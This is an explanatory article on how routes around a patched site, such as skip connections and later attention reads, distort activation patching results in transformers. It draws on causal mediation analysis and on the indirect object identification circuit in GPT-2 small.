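# How information routed around a patched site distorts activation patching in transformers

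## What patching one site measures

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies one internal value from the first run into the second, and records how the output changes. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Researchers apply it mostly to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list other names for it, including causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation.

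The site is the place where the researcher replaces the value. It may be the output of one component or the whole signal at some layer, at one or more words of the input. Everything outside the site keeps running on the second input. The output therefore depends on both the new value and whatever reaches it by other routes, which together make up the bypass. Transformers have many such routes because of how their layers pass information along.

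### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A transformer keeps one vector per token position and changes it by addition, layer after layer. This running sum is the residual stream. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, write layer $\ell$ as two steps:

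$$z_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \sum_i h_\ell^i(x_{\ell-1})$$

$$x_\ell = z_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(z_\ell)$$

Here $x_{\ell-1}$ is the stream from the layer below, each $h_\ell^i$ is an attention head, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small conventional network. The heads and the MLP each include a normalisation step that rescales their input. The separate $x_{\ell-1}$ term in the first line and $z_\ell$ term in the second are skip connections, which carry the earlier signal past the components unchanged. In some model families, such as Pythia, the heads and the MLP of a layer take the same input in parallel, so the two lines become one sum.

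The equations imply that the final stream is the sum of the starting vectors and the outputs of every head and MLP across all layers. Components can only add to the stream, so an early signal persists until a later component adds its opposite. After the last layer, a final normalisation and a matrix multiplication turn the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model considers it to be the next token.

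Attention heads differ from MLPs in one respect that matters throughout. The output of a head at position $t$ is a weighted sum over that position and the earlier ones:

$$h(x)_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_{OV}\, x_s$$

The weight $A_{t,s}$ is how much position $t$ attends to position $s$. The head computes it by matching a query vector from position $t$ against a key vector from position $s$. The weights determine where the head reads, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies. MLPs and normalisation steps work on each position separately, so only attention moves information between token positions. Once a head has copied information to a later position, the network holds it in two places, and patching one leaves the other unchanged.

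### Indirect object identification

Much of the evidence about patching comes from one task in one small model, GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple way to solve the task is to list the names in the sentence, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

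Wang and colleagues scored the model by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the indirect object was only 49%, because other words could also fill the slot.

Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups.

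| Group | Role |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about "John" from its first mention to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | Send the same signal, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | At the last token, steer the name mover heads away from the repeated name |
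| Name mover heads | At the last token, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Attend to names in the same way but push their logits down |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over the copying when the name mover heads are out of action |

Interpretability papers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so L9H9 is head 9 of layer 9. It is one of the name movers. The table covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues did not analyse the MLPs, although the model failed the task when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer.

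### The patching experiment

A patching experiment needs a clean input, which shows the behaviour, and a corrupted input, which is a matched prompt with the studied information changed. If the Mary and John sentence is the clean input, changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. Patching between these prompts locates whatever tracks the identity and position of the indirect object. Wang and colleagues instead replaced the three names with three unrelated ones. This also removes the repetition, so heads that detect repetition show an effect too. Components that respond identically to both prompts show no effect, even if they are important to the behaviour. For example, something in the model must establish that a name should come next, but neither corruption changes that.

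The experiment itself runs as follows:

1. Run the model on one of the two inputs and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on the other input, and overwrite the value at the chosen site with the saved one.
3. Let every later component recompute from the altered stream.
4. Compare the logit difference with that of the same run without the patch.
5. Repeat for the other sites of interest.

Write $Y(a, M(b))$ for the logit difference when the model runs on input $a$ while the site $M$ holds the value it takes on input $b$. Let $c$ be the clean input and $r$ the corrupted one, and let $Y(c)$ and $Y(r)$ stand for the unpatched runs. The copying can go in either direction:

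$$\text{noising effect} = Y(c) - Y(c, M(r))$$

$$\text{denoising effect} = Y(r, M(c)) - Y(r)$$

Noising damages a working run at one site, while denoising repairs a broken one. To compare results across prompts, researchers often divide either effect by the gap between the unpatched runs, $Y(c) - Y(r)$. For denoising, this gives the normalised recovery, the share of the lost behaviour that the patch restores. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it closed the whole gap. Values can fall outside this range, and a small gap makes the ratio unstable.

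Suppose the clean run scores 4 and the corrupted run scores 0. Noising one head lowers the clean run's score by 50% of the gap, to 2. Denoising the same head raises the corrupted run's score by only 25% of the gap, to 1. Both measurements are correct. They swap the same two values of the head, but the rest of the network is processing the clean input in one case and the corrupted input in the other.

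Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. They illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron (a single unit of an MLP) in the next layer reads the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the behaviour. Denoising restores it only at the neuron, because restoring the head's output alone still leaves "Peace" missing.

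Patching the neuron also succeeds because its clean value comes from a run in which everything upstream was clean, so the patch supplies a result already computed from the head and both words. A high denoising score at a late site therefore does not show that the computation happens there.

The choice of metric also shapes the result. Heimersheim and Nanda favour the logit difference because it is close to linear in the residual stream, so a component that adds a given vector shifts the score by roughly the same amount whatever the baseline. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Zhang and Nanda (2023) saw this effect in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, where they patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family, during factual recall. The last token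 of the subject's name looked considerably more important when measured by probability than by logit difference. The logit difference can also mislead, because a corrupted run often favours the wrong answer strongly. A patch that merely disrupts the model can then lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a partial repair.

### Two uses of "direct" and "indirect"

The literature on patching uses the terms "direct effect" and "indirect effect" for two different divisions, and the same experiment can fall under both.

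In causal inference, mediation analysis divides the input's effect on the output into the part that passes through the site, called the mediator, and the part that passes around it. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes the indirect effect as covering all pathways through the mediator and the direct effect as covering all the others. When the mediator is an attention head, the "direct" effect therefore includes every route around the head, even one that runs through dozens of other components.

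Circuit analysis, which traces how components combine to produce a behaviour, divides the effect of a component. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, explain this with a diagram of three nodes in their study of Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind with 70 billion parameters. Node A feeds B and also feeds C, and C feeds B:

$$A \to B, \qquad A \to C \to B$$

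The total effect of A on B is the change in B when a researcher forces A to a new value and lets C respond. To measure the direct effect, the researcher changes only the value that A passes to B, while C still receives the old one. This is easy in a transformer because B's input, before normalisation, is a sum of earlier outputs, so the researcher can subtract A's old output and add the new one. Path patching builds on this kind of intervention.

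A component's total effect can differ greatly from its direct effect. Lieberum and colleagues compared the two for 45 heads and MLPs in Chinchilla with large direct effects on its answers to multiple-choice questions, and found that they were only loosely related. Head L24H18 stood out for its large total effect, most of it through other heads. It moves information from the text of the correct option to the final token, and later heads use that information to find the matching letter. The S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small also act through other heads, by changing where the name mover heads attend.

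| Field | Whose effect | Direct part | Indirect part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation analysis | The input's | All routes around the site | All routes through the site |
| Circuit analysis | A component's | The route from the component straight to the output | Routes through later components |

An ordinary patch on a head measures a single effect that has two names. It is called an indirect effect in mediation analysis, because the input affects the output through the head, and the head's total effect in circuit analysis, because everything after the head is recomputed. A large "indirect effect" in a patching paper therefore doesn't show whether the head writes to the output directly or acts through later components.

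### Pearl's formulas and the names in use

The mediation terms go back to Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). In one of Pearl's examples, a drug given for a disease causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug's natural direct effect is the change in the disease when each patient gets the drug but takes the amount of aspirin they would have taken untreated. Its natural indirect effect is the change when each patient doesn't get the drug but takes the amount of aspirin they would have taken under treatment.

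Let $x^*$ be the reference condition and $x$ the new one. In the notation used above for patching, and leaving out the average over patients or prompts, the definitions are:

$$\mathrm{NDE}(x^* \to x) = Y(x, M(x^*)) - Y(x^*)$$

$$\mathrm{NIE}(x^* \to x) = Y(x^*, M(x)) - Y(x^*)$$

The total effect is $Y(x) - Y(x^*)$. In a linear system it equals the sum of the two. In general, Pearl proved, it equals the indirect effect of the change minus the direct effect of the reverse change:

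$$\mathrm{TE}(x^* \to x) = \mathrm{NIE}(x^* \to x) - \mathrm{NDE}(x \to x^*)$$

With the corrupted input as reference, the natural indirect effect is the denoising effect, which is 1 in the example with scores of 4, 0, 2 and 1. The natural direct effect is the score of the noised run minus that of the corrupted run, which is 2. The two add up to 3, but the total effect is 4. Pearl's identity still holds because it subtracts the reverse direct effect, 1 − 4 = −3, from the indirect effect, giving 1 − (−3) = 4. The difference of 1 between the sum and the total effect is the interaction term, the amount by which the noising effect exceeds the denoising effect.

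If the clean input is the reference, the names swap, and the natural indirect effect is $Y(c, M(r)) - Y(c)$, the noising effect with its sign reversed. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used this setup in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, which brought Pearl's definitions to language models. They measured the probability of "he" relative to "she" after a prompt such as "The nurse said that". Changing "nurse" to "man" raised this ratio from about 0.14 to about 13.1. To measure the indirect effect, they kept the nurse prompt and gave one neuron or attention head the value it takes on the edited prompt. This is noising if the nurse prompt, which shows the stereotype, counts as clean. They reported effects as proportional changes rather than in logits.

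Other authors define the natural indirect effect in its noising form. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) defines it as $\mathbb{E}[Y(a)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(a, M(a'))]$, which leaves the treatment at $a$ and moves only the mediator to its baseline. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow the same convention, with $a$ as the clean input, because noising is the more common experiment. They call the denoising effect the "pure indirect effect".

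| Patch | Pearl, corrupted input as reference | Pearl, clean input as reference | Vaidyanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Natural indirect effect | Total minus natural direct effect, sign reversed | Pure indirect effect |
| Noising | Total minus natural direct effect | Natural indirect effect, sign reversed | Natural indirect effect |

The term "natural indirect effect" in a paper may therefore refer to either experiment, and only the formula reliably shows which. Sometimes the choice of experiment makes little difference. Vig and colleagues found that the total effect in their data was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which they considered surprising for a nonlinear model.

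The choice between noising and denoising can determine whether a site seems to carry all of an effect or none of it. *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (Kawakami and Tian, 2026) gives an example in which smoking $X$ raises blood pressure $M$, and heart disease $Y$ depends on the product of the two. If we leave out the random terms and set $M = X$ and $Y = X \times M$, going from $X = 0$ to $X = 1$ raises $Y$ from 0 to 1. With $X = 1$ as the clean input and $X = 0$ as the corrupted one, noising $M$ gives $Y = 1 \times 0 = 0$. The noising effect is therefore 1, and blood pressure seems to carry the whole effect. Denoising $M$ gives $Y = 0 \times 1 = 0$, so the denoising effect is 0 and blood pressure seems to carry none of it.

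### What "confounding" means here

Patching avoids the confounding that can occur in observational studies, where a confounder is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. If smokers drink more than other people, for example, a naive comparison would attribute harm from alcohol to smoking. In patching, the experimenter chooses both inputs and sets the activation, so no hidden factor determines which runs receive the patch.

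Mediation studies face a further difficulty when the treatment changes a variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) lists the absence of such a variable among the conditions for estimating natural direct and indirect effects. Transformers violate this condition throughout, because the residual stream entering a layer depends on the input, feeds the component under study, and also bypasses it through the skip connection.

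In a clinical trial, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. But as Vig and colleagues point out, a researcher can run a network on the same input under any intervention. The researcher can therefore compute all four scores, $Y(c)$, $Y(r)$, $Y(c, M(r))$ and $Y(r, M(c))$, exactly for every pair of prompts, without statistical assumptions.

"Confounding" in activation patching is thus the error of attributing the noising effect to the patched site alone. The effect correctly measures how the output changes when one activation changes and the bypass stays clean, but it depends on what the other routes carry at the time. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two components that each suffice for a behaviour. Noising either one changes nothing, because the other still produces the behaviour, while denoising either one restores it in full. A researcher who only noised them one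 at a time would attribute the behaviour to neither component, even though it depends entirely on the pair.

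## The skip connection around a patched component

Redundant pairs of components arise only in some tasks, but the skip connections give every head and MLP in a transformer a bypass.

### What the bypass contains

Suppose a researcher patches head $i$ in layer $\ell$. The stream that the layer's MLP and all later layers receive is

$$z_\ell = \underbrace{x_{\ell-1} + \sum_{j \ne i} h_\ell^j(x_{\ell-1})}_{\text{bypass}} + \underbrace{h_\ell^i(x_{\ell-1})}_{\text{site}}$$

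The patch replaces only the last term. The residual stream entering the layer and the outputs of the other heads still come from the run's own input, and together they form the head's bypass. For an MLP, the bypass is the stream $z_\ell$ that skips past it. In parallel models such as Pythia, a head's bypass also includes the output of the MLP in the same layer.

Components only add to the residual stream, so the information a head uses also bypasses the head in $x_{\ell-1}$. Only patching the entire stream at every token position removes this bypass. Later layers then repeat what they computed in the run that supplied the patch, so the patch recovers the whole effect whichever layer is patched and cannot show where the effect arises.

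### Four runs and three effects

With one site and one bypass, each either clean or corrupted, there are four possible runs.

| Run | Site | Bypass | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean | $Y(c)$ |
| Denoised | Clean | Corrupted | $Y(r, M(c))$ |
| Noised | Corrupted | Clean | $Y(c, M(r))$ |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | Corrupted | $Y(r)$ |

Starting from the corrupted run, a researcher can switch only the site to clean, which gives the denoising effect $D$, or only the bypass, which gives the bypass effect $B$:

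$$D = Y(r, M(c)) - Y(r), \qquad B = Y(c, M(r)) - Y(r)$$

Written out in full, the interaction term $I$ is

$$I = Y(c) - Y(c, M(r)) - Y(r, M(c)) + Y(r)$$

In the sum $D + B + I$, both patched scores cancel and $Y(c) - Y(r)$ remains, so

$$\text{total effect} = D + B + I, \qquad \text{noising effect} = D + I$$

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that $D$ is the effect along the route through the site, with every bypass route held at its corrupted value. $B$ is the effect along all the bypass routes, with the site held at its corrupted value. $I$ is the part of the total effect that appears only when the site and the bypass routes change together. Epidemiologists call it the mediated interaction, and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* expresses it with the same four outcomes.

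Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect "pure", but that label depends on which input serves as the baseline. Swapping the labels of the clean and corrupted inputs exchanges the noising and denoising effects and reverses their signs, but leaves $I$ unchanged. Each experiment measures the site's effect against one background, and neither isolates a contribution that holds for every background.

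### A maximum and a product

Two examples, where each signal is 0 or 1, show how far the measurements can differ. The output is the larger of the site's signal and the bypass's signal in the first example, and their product in the second.

| | Maximum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run (site 1, bypass 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Denoised run (site 1, bypass 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Noised run (site 0, bypass 1) | 1 | 0 |
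| Corrupted run (site 0, bypass 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising effect | 1 | 0 |
| Noising effect | 0 | 1 |
| Bypass effect | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction term | −1 | +1 |

The total effect is 1 in both cases. With the maximum, the site and the bypass can each produce the whole output, so their separate effects add up to 2, and an interaction of −1 corrects for the double counting. With the product, neither has an effect alone, so the interaction is the entire effect, as in the earlier example of smoking and blood pressure. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* describes a similar case from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug and the protein it activates are each useless without the other.

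Heimersheim and Nanda call these OR and AND structures. Their pair of redundant components forms an OR, and their "Nobel Peace" circuit contains an AND. When a researcher patches one of the two inputs, the other input's signal arrives through the bypass. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that OR structures appear in transformers as redundant heads working in parallel, and AND structures as heads that depend on earlier ones.

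### The recanting witness

Researchers in causal inference studied how to separate one route from the others long before activation patching. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when experiments can determine the effect along chosen routes. Their main example is AZT, a drug for AIDS patients that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. Everything in the example except the headaches affects survival directly.

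Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. Pneumonia would then need to have its value with AZT on its direct route to survival and, at the same time, its value without AZT on its route through antibiotics. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness because, like a witness who changes their story, it takes different values on different routes. In general, a recanting witness is a variable that the treatment affects through an included route, and that affects the outcome through both an included and an excluded route.

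Avin and colleagues proved that no set of experiments can determine the effect when a recanting witness exists. Without one, experiments are enough, provided no hidden factor influences more than one variable. For example, experiments can answer the same question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* gives a simpler form of the rule, in which each arrow leaving the treatment may carry only one treatment value. The antibiotics question violates this rule because the arrow from AZT to pneumonia would have to carry both "AZT" and "no AZT".

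The proof uses two small models that no experiment can distinguish. There are three equally common types of patient, and a variable $R$ responds to treatment as follows.

| Patient type | $R$ in model A, untreated → treated | $R$ in model B, untreated → treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| 2 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| 3 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

In both models, $R$ equals 1 for two thirds of untreated patients and one third of treated ones, so every trial gives the same results under either model. But treatment raises $R$ for a third of patients in model A and for none in model B. If one route carries the treated value of $R$ and another carries the untreated value, the outcome depends on each patient's combination of the two values. A trial cannot reveal that combination, because each patient is in only one condition. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*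 (2026) still treats such effects as impossible to determine without stronger assumptions.

In a transformer, the residual stream entering a layer is a recanting witness for every component in that layer. In a denoised run, the patched component gives the output it would give if this stream were clean, while the skip connection carries the stream's corrupted value.

The identification problem does not arise for a network, because we can run it on both inputs and see exactly how the values pair up. Human studies have to assume that a patient's outcome under one treatment is statistically independent of what the mediator would have been under the other. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (Breum, Didelez and colleagues, 2025) explains that even an experiment cannot verify this assumption. Without it, the data give only a range of possible effects. The paper also discusses an alternative,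 which is to imagine splitting the treatment into a part that acts on the mediator and a part that acts on the outcome directly. A four-arm trial could then assign the two parts separately. Activation patching amounts to such a trial, with the four runs as its arms.

Rerunning the network does not remove the interaction, because it is a property of the function the network computes. The interaction and the recanting witness can also occur separately. In the earlier example where heart disease is the product of smoking and blood pressure, the interaction accounts for the whole effect even though there is no recanting witness. Neither is a problem in linear models. The interaction term is always zero, and Avin and colleagues mention these models as a case where the effect can be determined despite a recanting witness.

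### The interaction as curvature

The size of the interaction depends on how the later layers respond to the stream. Let $\Psi(z)$ be the score as a function of the stream $z$ that the site writes to. Let $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ be the changes in the site and the bypass from the corrupted run to the clean one. As a simple example, let $z$ be a single number and $\Psi(z) = z^2$. The interaction is then

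$$(z + \delta_M + \delta_B)^2 - (z + \delta_M)^2 - (z + \delta_B)^2 + z^2 = 2\,\delta_M\,\delta_B$$

This is the product of the site's change, the bypass's change and the second derivative of $\Psi$, which is 2. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the same holds for a full transformer, where the changes are vectors and the second derivatives form a matrix, the Hessian. The proof has three steps:

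1. Let $g(s,t) = \Psi(z_r + s\,\delta_M + t\,\delta_B)$, where $z_r$ is the stream in the corrupted run. Raising $s$ from 0 to 1 switches the site to clean, and raising $t$ does the same for the bypass.
2. The denoising effect is the change in $g$ as $s$ rises with $t = 0$. The noising effect is the same change with $t = 1$.
3. Their difference therefore measures how much the slope in $s$ changes as $t$ rises, which is the integral of the mixed second derivative of $g$.

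The result is

$$I = \delta_M^\top\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |I| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_{z \in P} \|\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\|$$

Here $P$ is the parallelogram whose corners are the streams of the four runs, and $\bar{H}$ is the Hessian averaged over $P$. The interaction is zero if the input change leaves either the site or the bypass unaffected. It is also zero if $\Psi$ is affine (a linear function plus a constant) on $P$, because the effects of the two changes then add. The interaction can be zero even when neither condition holds, because positive and negative curvature can cancel in the average.

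The maximum and the product are consistent with this account. If the two signals add up in the residual stream, their sum is 0, 1 or 2. The maximum (OR) increases with the first unit of the sum and then levels off, so the interaction is negative. The product (AND) increases only with the second unit, so the interaction is positive.

Several operations in a transformer are nonlinear. Normalisation divides the residual stream by its size, so the same addition has a smaller effect when the rest of the stream is large. Attention multiplies queries by keys, then multiplies the resulting weights by the content it copies. In the IOI task, the S-inhibition heads change where the name mover heads attend, while the bypass carries the names themselves. The output depends on both, much as in the product case.

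Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked the effect of distance in six GPT-2 small heads by gradually moving each head's patched activation from its clean value to its corrupted one. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as the formula predicts if the average curvature stays about the same.

The formula also explains why models compiled with Tracr show almost no interaction between a site and its bypass. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers often use these models to test circuit-finding methods, because the correct circuit is known in advance. Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the effects of a site and its bypass usually add.

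Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction in all 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench collection. In 99 of them, the interaction was below $10^{-5}$ for every site and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching the site changed the output. A method that ignores interactions can therefore do well on these models and still fail on trained ones.

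### How often the two rankings disagree

Researchers often use patching to rank components, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the rankings of all attention heads under noising and denoising. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated.

| Task | What the corruption changes | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
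| Subject-verb agreement | One word, between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | Swaps the two names | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A gendered word | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | The last two digits of a year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Replaces all names with new ones | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Replaces all names with new ones | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | The last two digits of a year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

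In the greater-than task, the model completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In the corrupted prompt, the first year ends in 01.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the clean and corrupted prompts are, but the greater-than result shows that similar wording is not enough. The greater-than corruption changes about as little text as the agreement corruption, yet its correlation is only about half as high. The formula requires that the activations stay close or that the later layers respond almost linearly, and neither can be seen from the prompts.

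The two IOI results for GPT-2 small are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the corruption. But of the two corruptions, only replacing the names removes the repetition, so part of the gap may reflect a change in what the experiment traces. The correlation also includes every head, many with effects close to zero, so it does not show how much the rankings disagree about the important heads.

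The choice of metric also matters. Vig and colleagues found that direct and indirect effects added up to nearly the total effect when they changed only a pronoun in the prompt and patched the attention weights of individual heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this result to the small change in the prompt.

The small size of the effects may also explain why the separate effects nearly add up to the total. Vig and colleagues used a ratio of probabilities as their score, so contributions that add in logits multiply in the score. In GPT-2 small, changing the pronoun raised the ratio by only 25% on average. If a head multiplies the ratio by 1.1 and the bypass multiplies it by 1.15, the total increase is 26.5%, close to the 25% sum of the separate increases. But if each multiplies the ratio by 10, the separate increases are 900% and the joint increase is 9,900%. On the logit scale, the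 interaction is zero in both cases. The interaction term for a site therefore depends on the metric and the pair of prompts.

### What each measurement misses in GPT-2 small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts to see which heads the two rankings place differently. The corrupted prompts had new names throughout. The table gives average effects on the logit difference for seven of the 26 heads in the known circuit, with ranks out of 144 in brackets.

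| Head | Group | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | +0.544 (5) | +0.544 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | +0.001 (62) | +0.451 (7) | +0.451 |
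| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

L9H9 has the largest denoising effect of any head, but its noising effect is barely a ninth as large. For L9H6, the two effects have opposite signs. A researcher who only noised L9H6 would conclude that it harms the task, although it is one of the three name movers. These differences arise partly because later heads change their outputs when a name mover's contribution disappears.

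Denoising misses a different part of the circuit. Noising ranks all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in the top 26, while denoising ranks only one of them that high, L5H5 at 19th. Denoising also ranks L8H6, the most important head under noising, near the bottom.

These failures come from the corrupted prompts, which contain no repeated name. Restoring one of the heads that detect repetition therefore supplies only one part of the mechanism, while the other parts are still missing. The corrupted prompts also lack the names "Mary" and "John", so even a perfectly restored steering signal would direct the name movers to the wrong names. But the clean output of a name mover already contains "Mary", so adding it to the corrupted run directly raises the logit for "Mary".

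Choosing a corruption with less interaction does not solve the problem. When the corruption only swaps the names, the noising and denoising rankings nearly agree because both miss the four induction heads. Noising places none of them, including L5H5, in the top 26.

### Should researchers report the interaction or remove it?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should treat the interaction as a result in its own right. Ranking heads by denoising would remove the interaction, but also the heads that detect the repeated name. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who make the same argument for medicine in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*.

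In one of Ikram and VanderWeele's simplified examples, acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation leads to cancer only if the reflux continues. In another, radiation damages the gonads, and the damage causes infertility even after the exposure ends. Both effects run entirely through the mediator, but the reflux effect is due entirely to interaction between the cause and the mediator, which plays no part in the radiation effect. Removing the cause after the damage has begun can therefore prevent the disease only in the reflux example.

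In the IOI circuit, the interaction and the denoising effect together distinguish several groups of heads, although no single column of the table shows all the differences between them. The name movers have a positive denoising effect and a negative interaction. The heads that detect repetition have a denoising effect near zero and a positive interaction. The negative name movers have a negative denoising effect and a positive interaction.

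Independent work supports using the gap between noising and denoising in this way. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to edges, which are one component's contributions to another's input. They labelled an edge AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. They then removed one or two edges of the same type leading into the same component of GPT-2 small.

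Removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one OR edge did little damage, and removing a second ADDER edge increased the damage. The single removals partly repeat the test that defined the labels, but the double removals provide new evidence. Chen and colleagues also found that almost all the OR edges into a component came from heads with the same function, while AND edges usually came from heads with different functions. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) adopts the same three types.

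The labels are not fully reliable. If one method selects many more edges than the other, some ADDER edges are misclassified, so Chen and colleagues kept the two sets about equal in size. The share of each type also depended strongly on the search algorithm. Circuits built with both methods were more complete than circuits built with noising alone, but reproduced the model's behaviour no better.

A single interaction term also doesn't show whether a head helps or harms the task. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results, L3H0 and L10H7 both have positive interactions, although one helps the task and the other harms it. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the spread of the denoising effect across prompts was larger than the magnitude of its average, so the averages may describe few individual prompts well. The interactions matched groups of heads whose roles earlier work had already established,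 and Vaidyanathan and colleagues caution that heads in other models may not fall into such clear groups.

A near-zero interaction does not guarantee that a head's effect is independent of other heads. Head L11H2 has an interaction of only +0.002, yet its noising effect goes from −0.36 to +0.24 once the name movers are ablated. The interaction compares a fully clean bypass with a fully corrupted one, while ablating a few heads creates a mixture of the two. This measurement contradicts their strongest claim, that the interaction can identify cases where patching results are trustworthy without searching through combinations of components.

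A large value is more informative, because it proves that the site's effect depends on the bypass. All sites share the clean and corrupted runs, so a researcher who already noises every head needs only one more patched run per head to compute the value. For GPT-2 small, this raises the number of patched runs per pair of prompts from 144 to 288. L9H9, the model's strongest name mover, would seem hardly to matter if judged by its noising effect alone.

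## Other token positions and later attention reads

Like the skip connections, attention can carry information around a patch. Later heads can read copies of the original signal at other token positions and write it back to the patched position.

### Which sites block every route

Let $S$ be a set of sites, each of them the residual stream at one position and layer. $S$ blocks the bypass if every route from a changed input token to the output passes through a site in $S$. The patched run then reproduces the other run exactly:

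$$Y(r, S(c)) = Y(c), \qquad Y(c, S(r)) = Y(r)$$

This holds because every line of dependence traced back from the output ends either at a site in $S$ or at an input token that is the same in both prompts. In the first equation, these sites and tokens all have their clean values, so the output does too.

The sites in $S$ can lie in different layers. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) defines a patched run for any combination of positions and layers. The network computes its activations in the usual order and substitutes the saved value at each patched site.

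| Patched site | Blocks every route? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of all changed tokens | Yes | The prompts differ nowhere else |
| Residual stream at all positions of one layer | Yes | Later layers receive nothing else |
| Residual stream at the final position, after the last attention layer | Yes | The remaining steps work on each position separately |
| Residual stream at a changed token, after a head has copied from it | Usually not | Later heads can read the copy |
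| Residual stream at the final position, before the last relevant read | No | Later heads still bring in the old signal |
| One component's output at all positions | No | The skip connections carry the stream past it |

Each position in a GPT-style model attends only to itself and earlier positions, so activations before the first changed token are the same in both runs. Patching every position from that token onward therefore covers all the positions where the runs can differ.

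Patching the whole layer is a useful check on the code, because anything short of full recovery means there is a mistake. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied this patch to TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts labels for rows of a table, and recovered about 100% of the effect at every layer. They considered this consistent with a highly distributed representation, but recovery would be just as complete if every layer kept all the relevant information in a single position.

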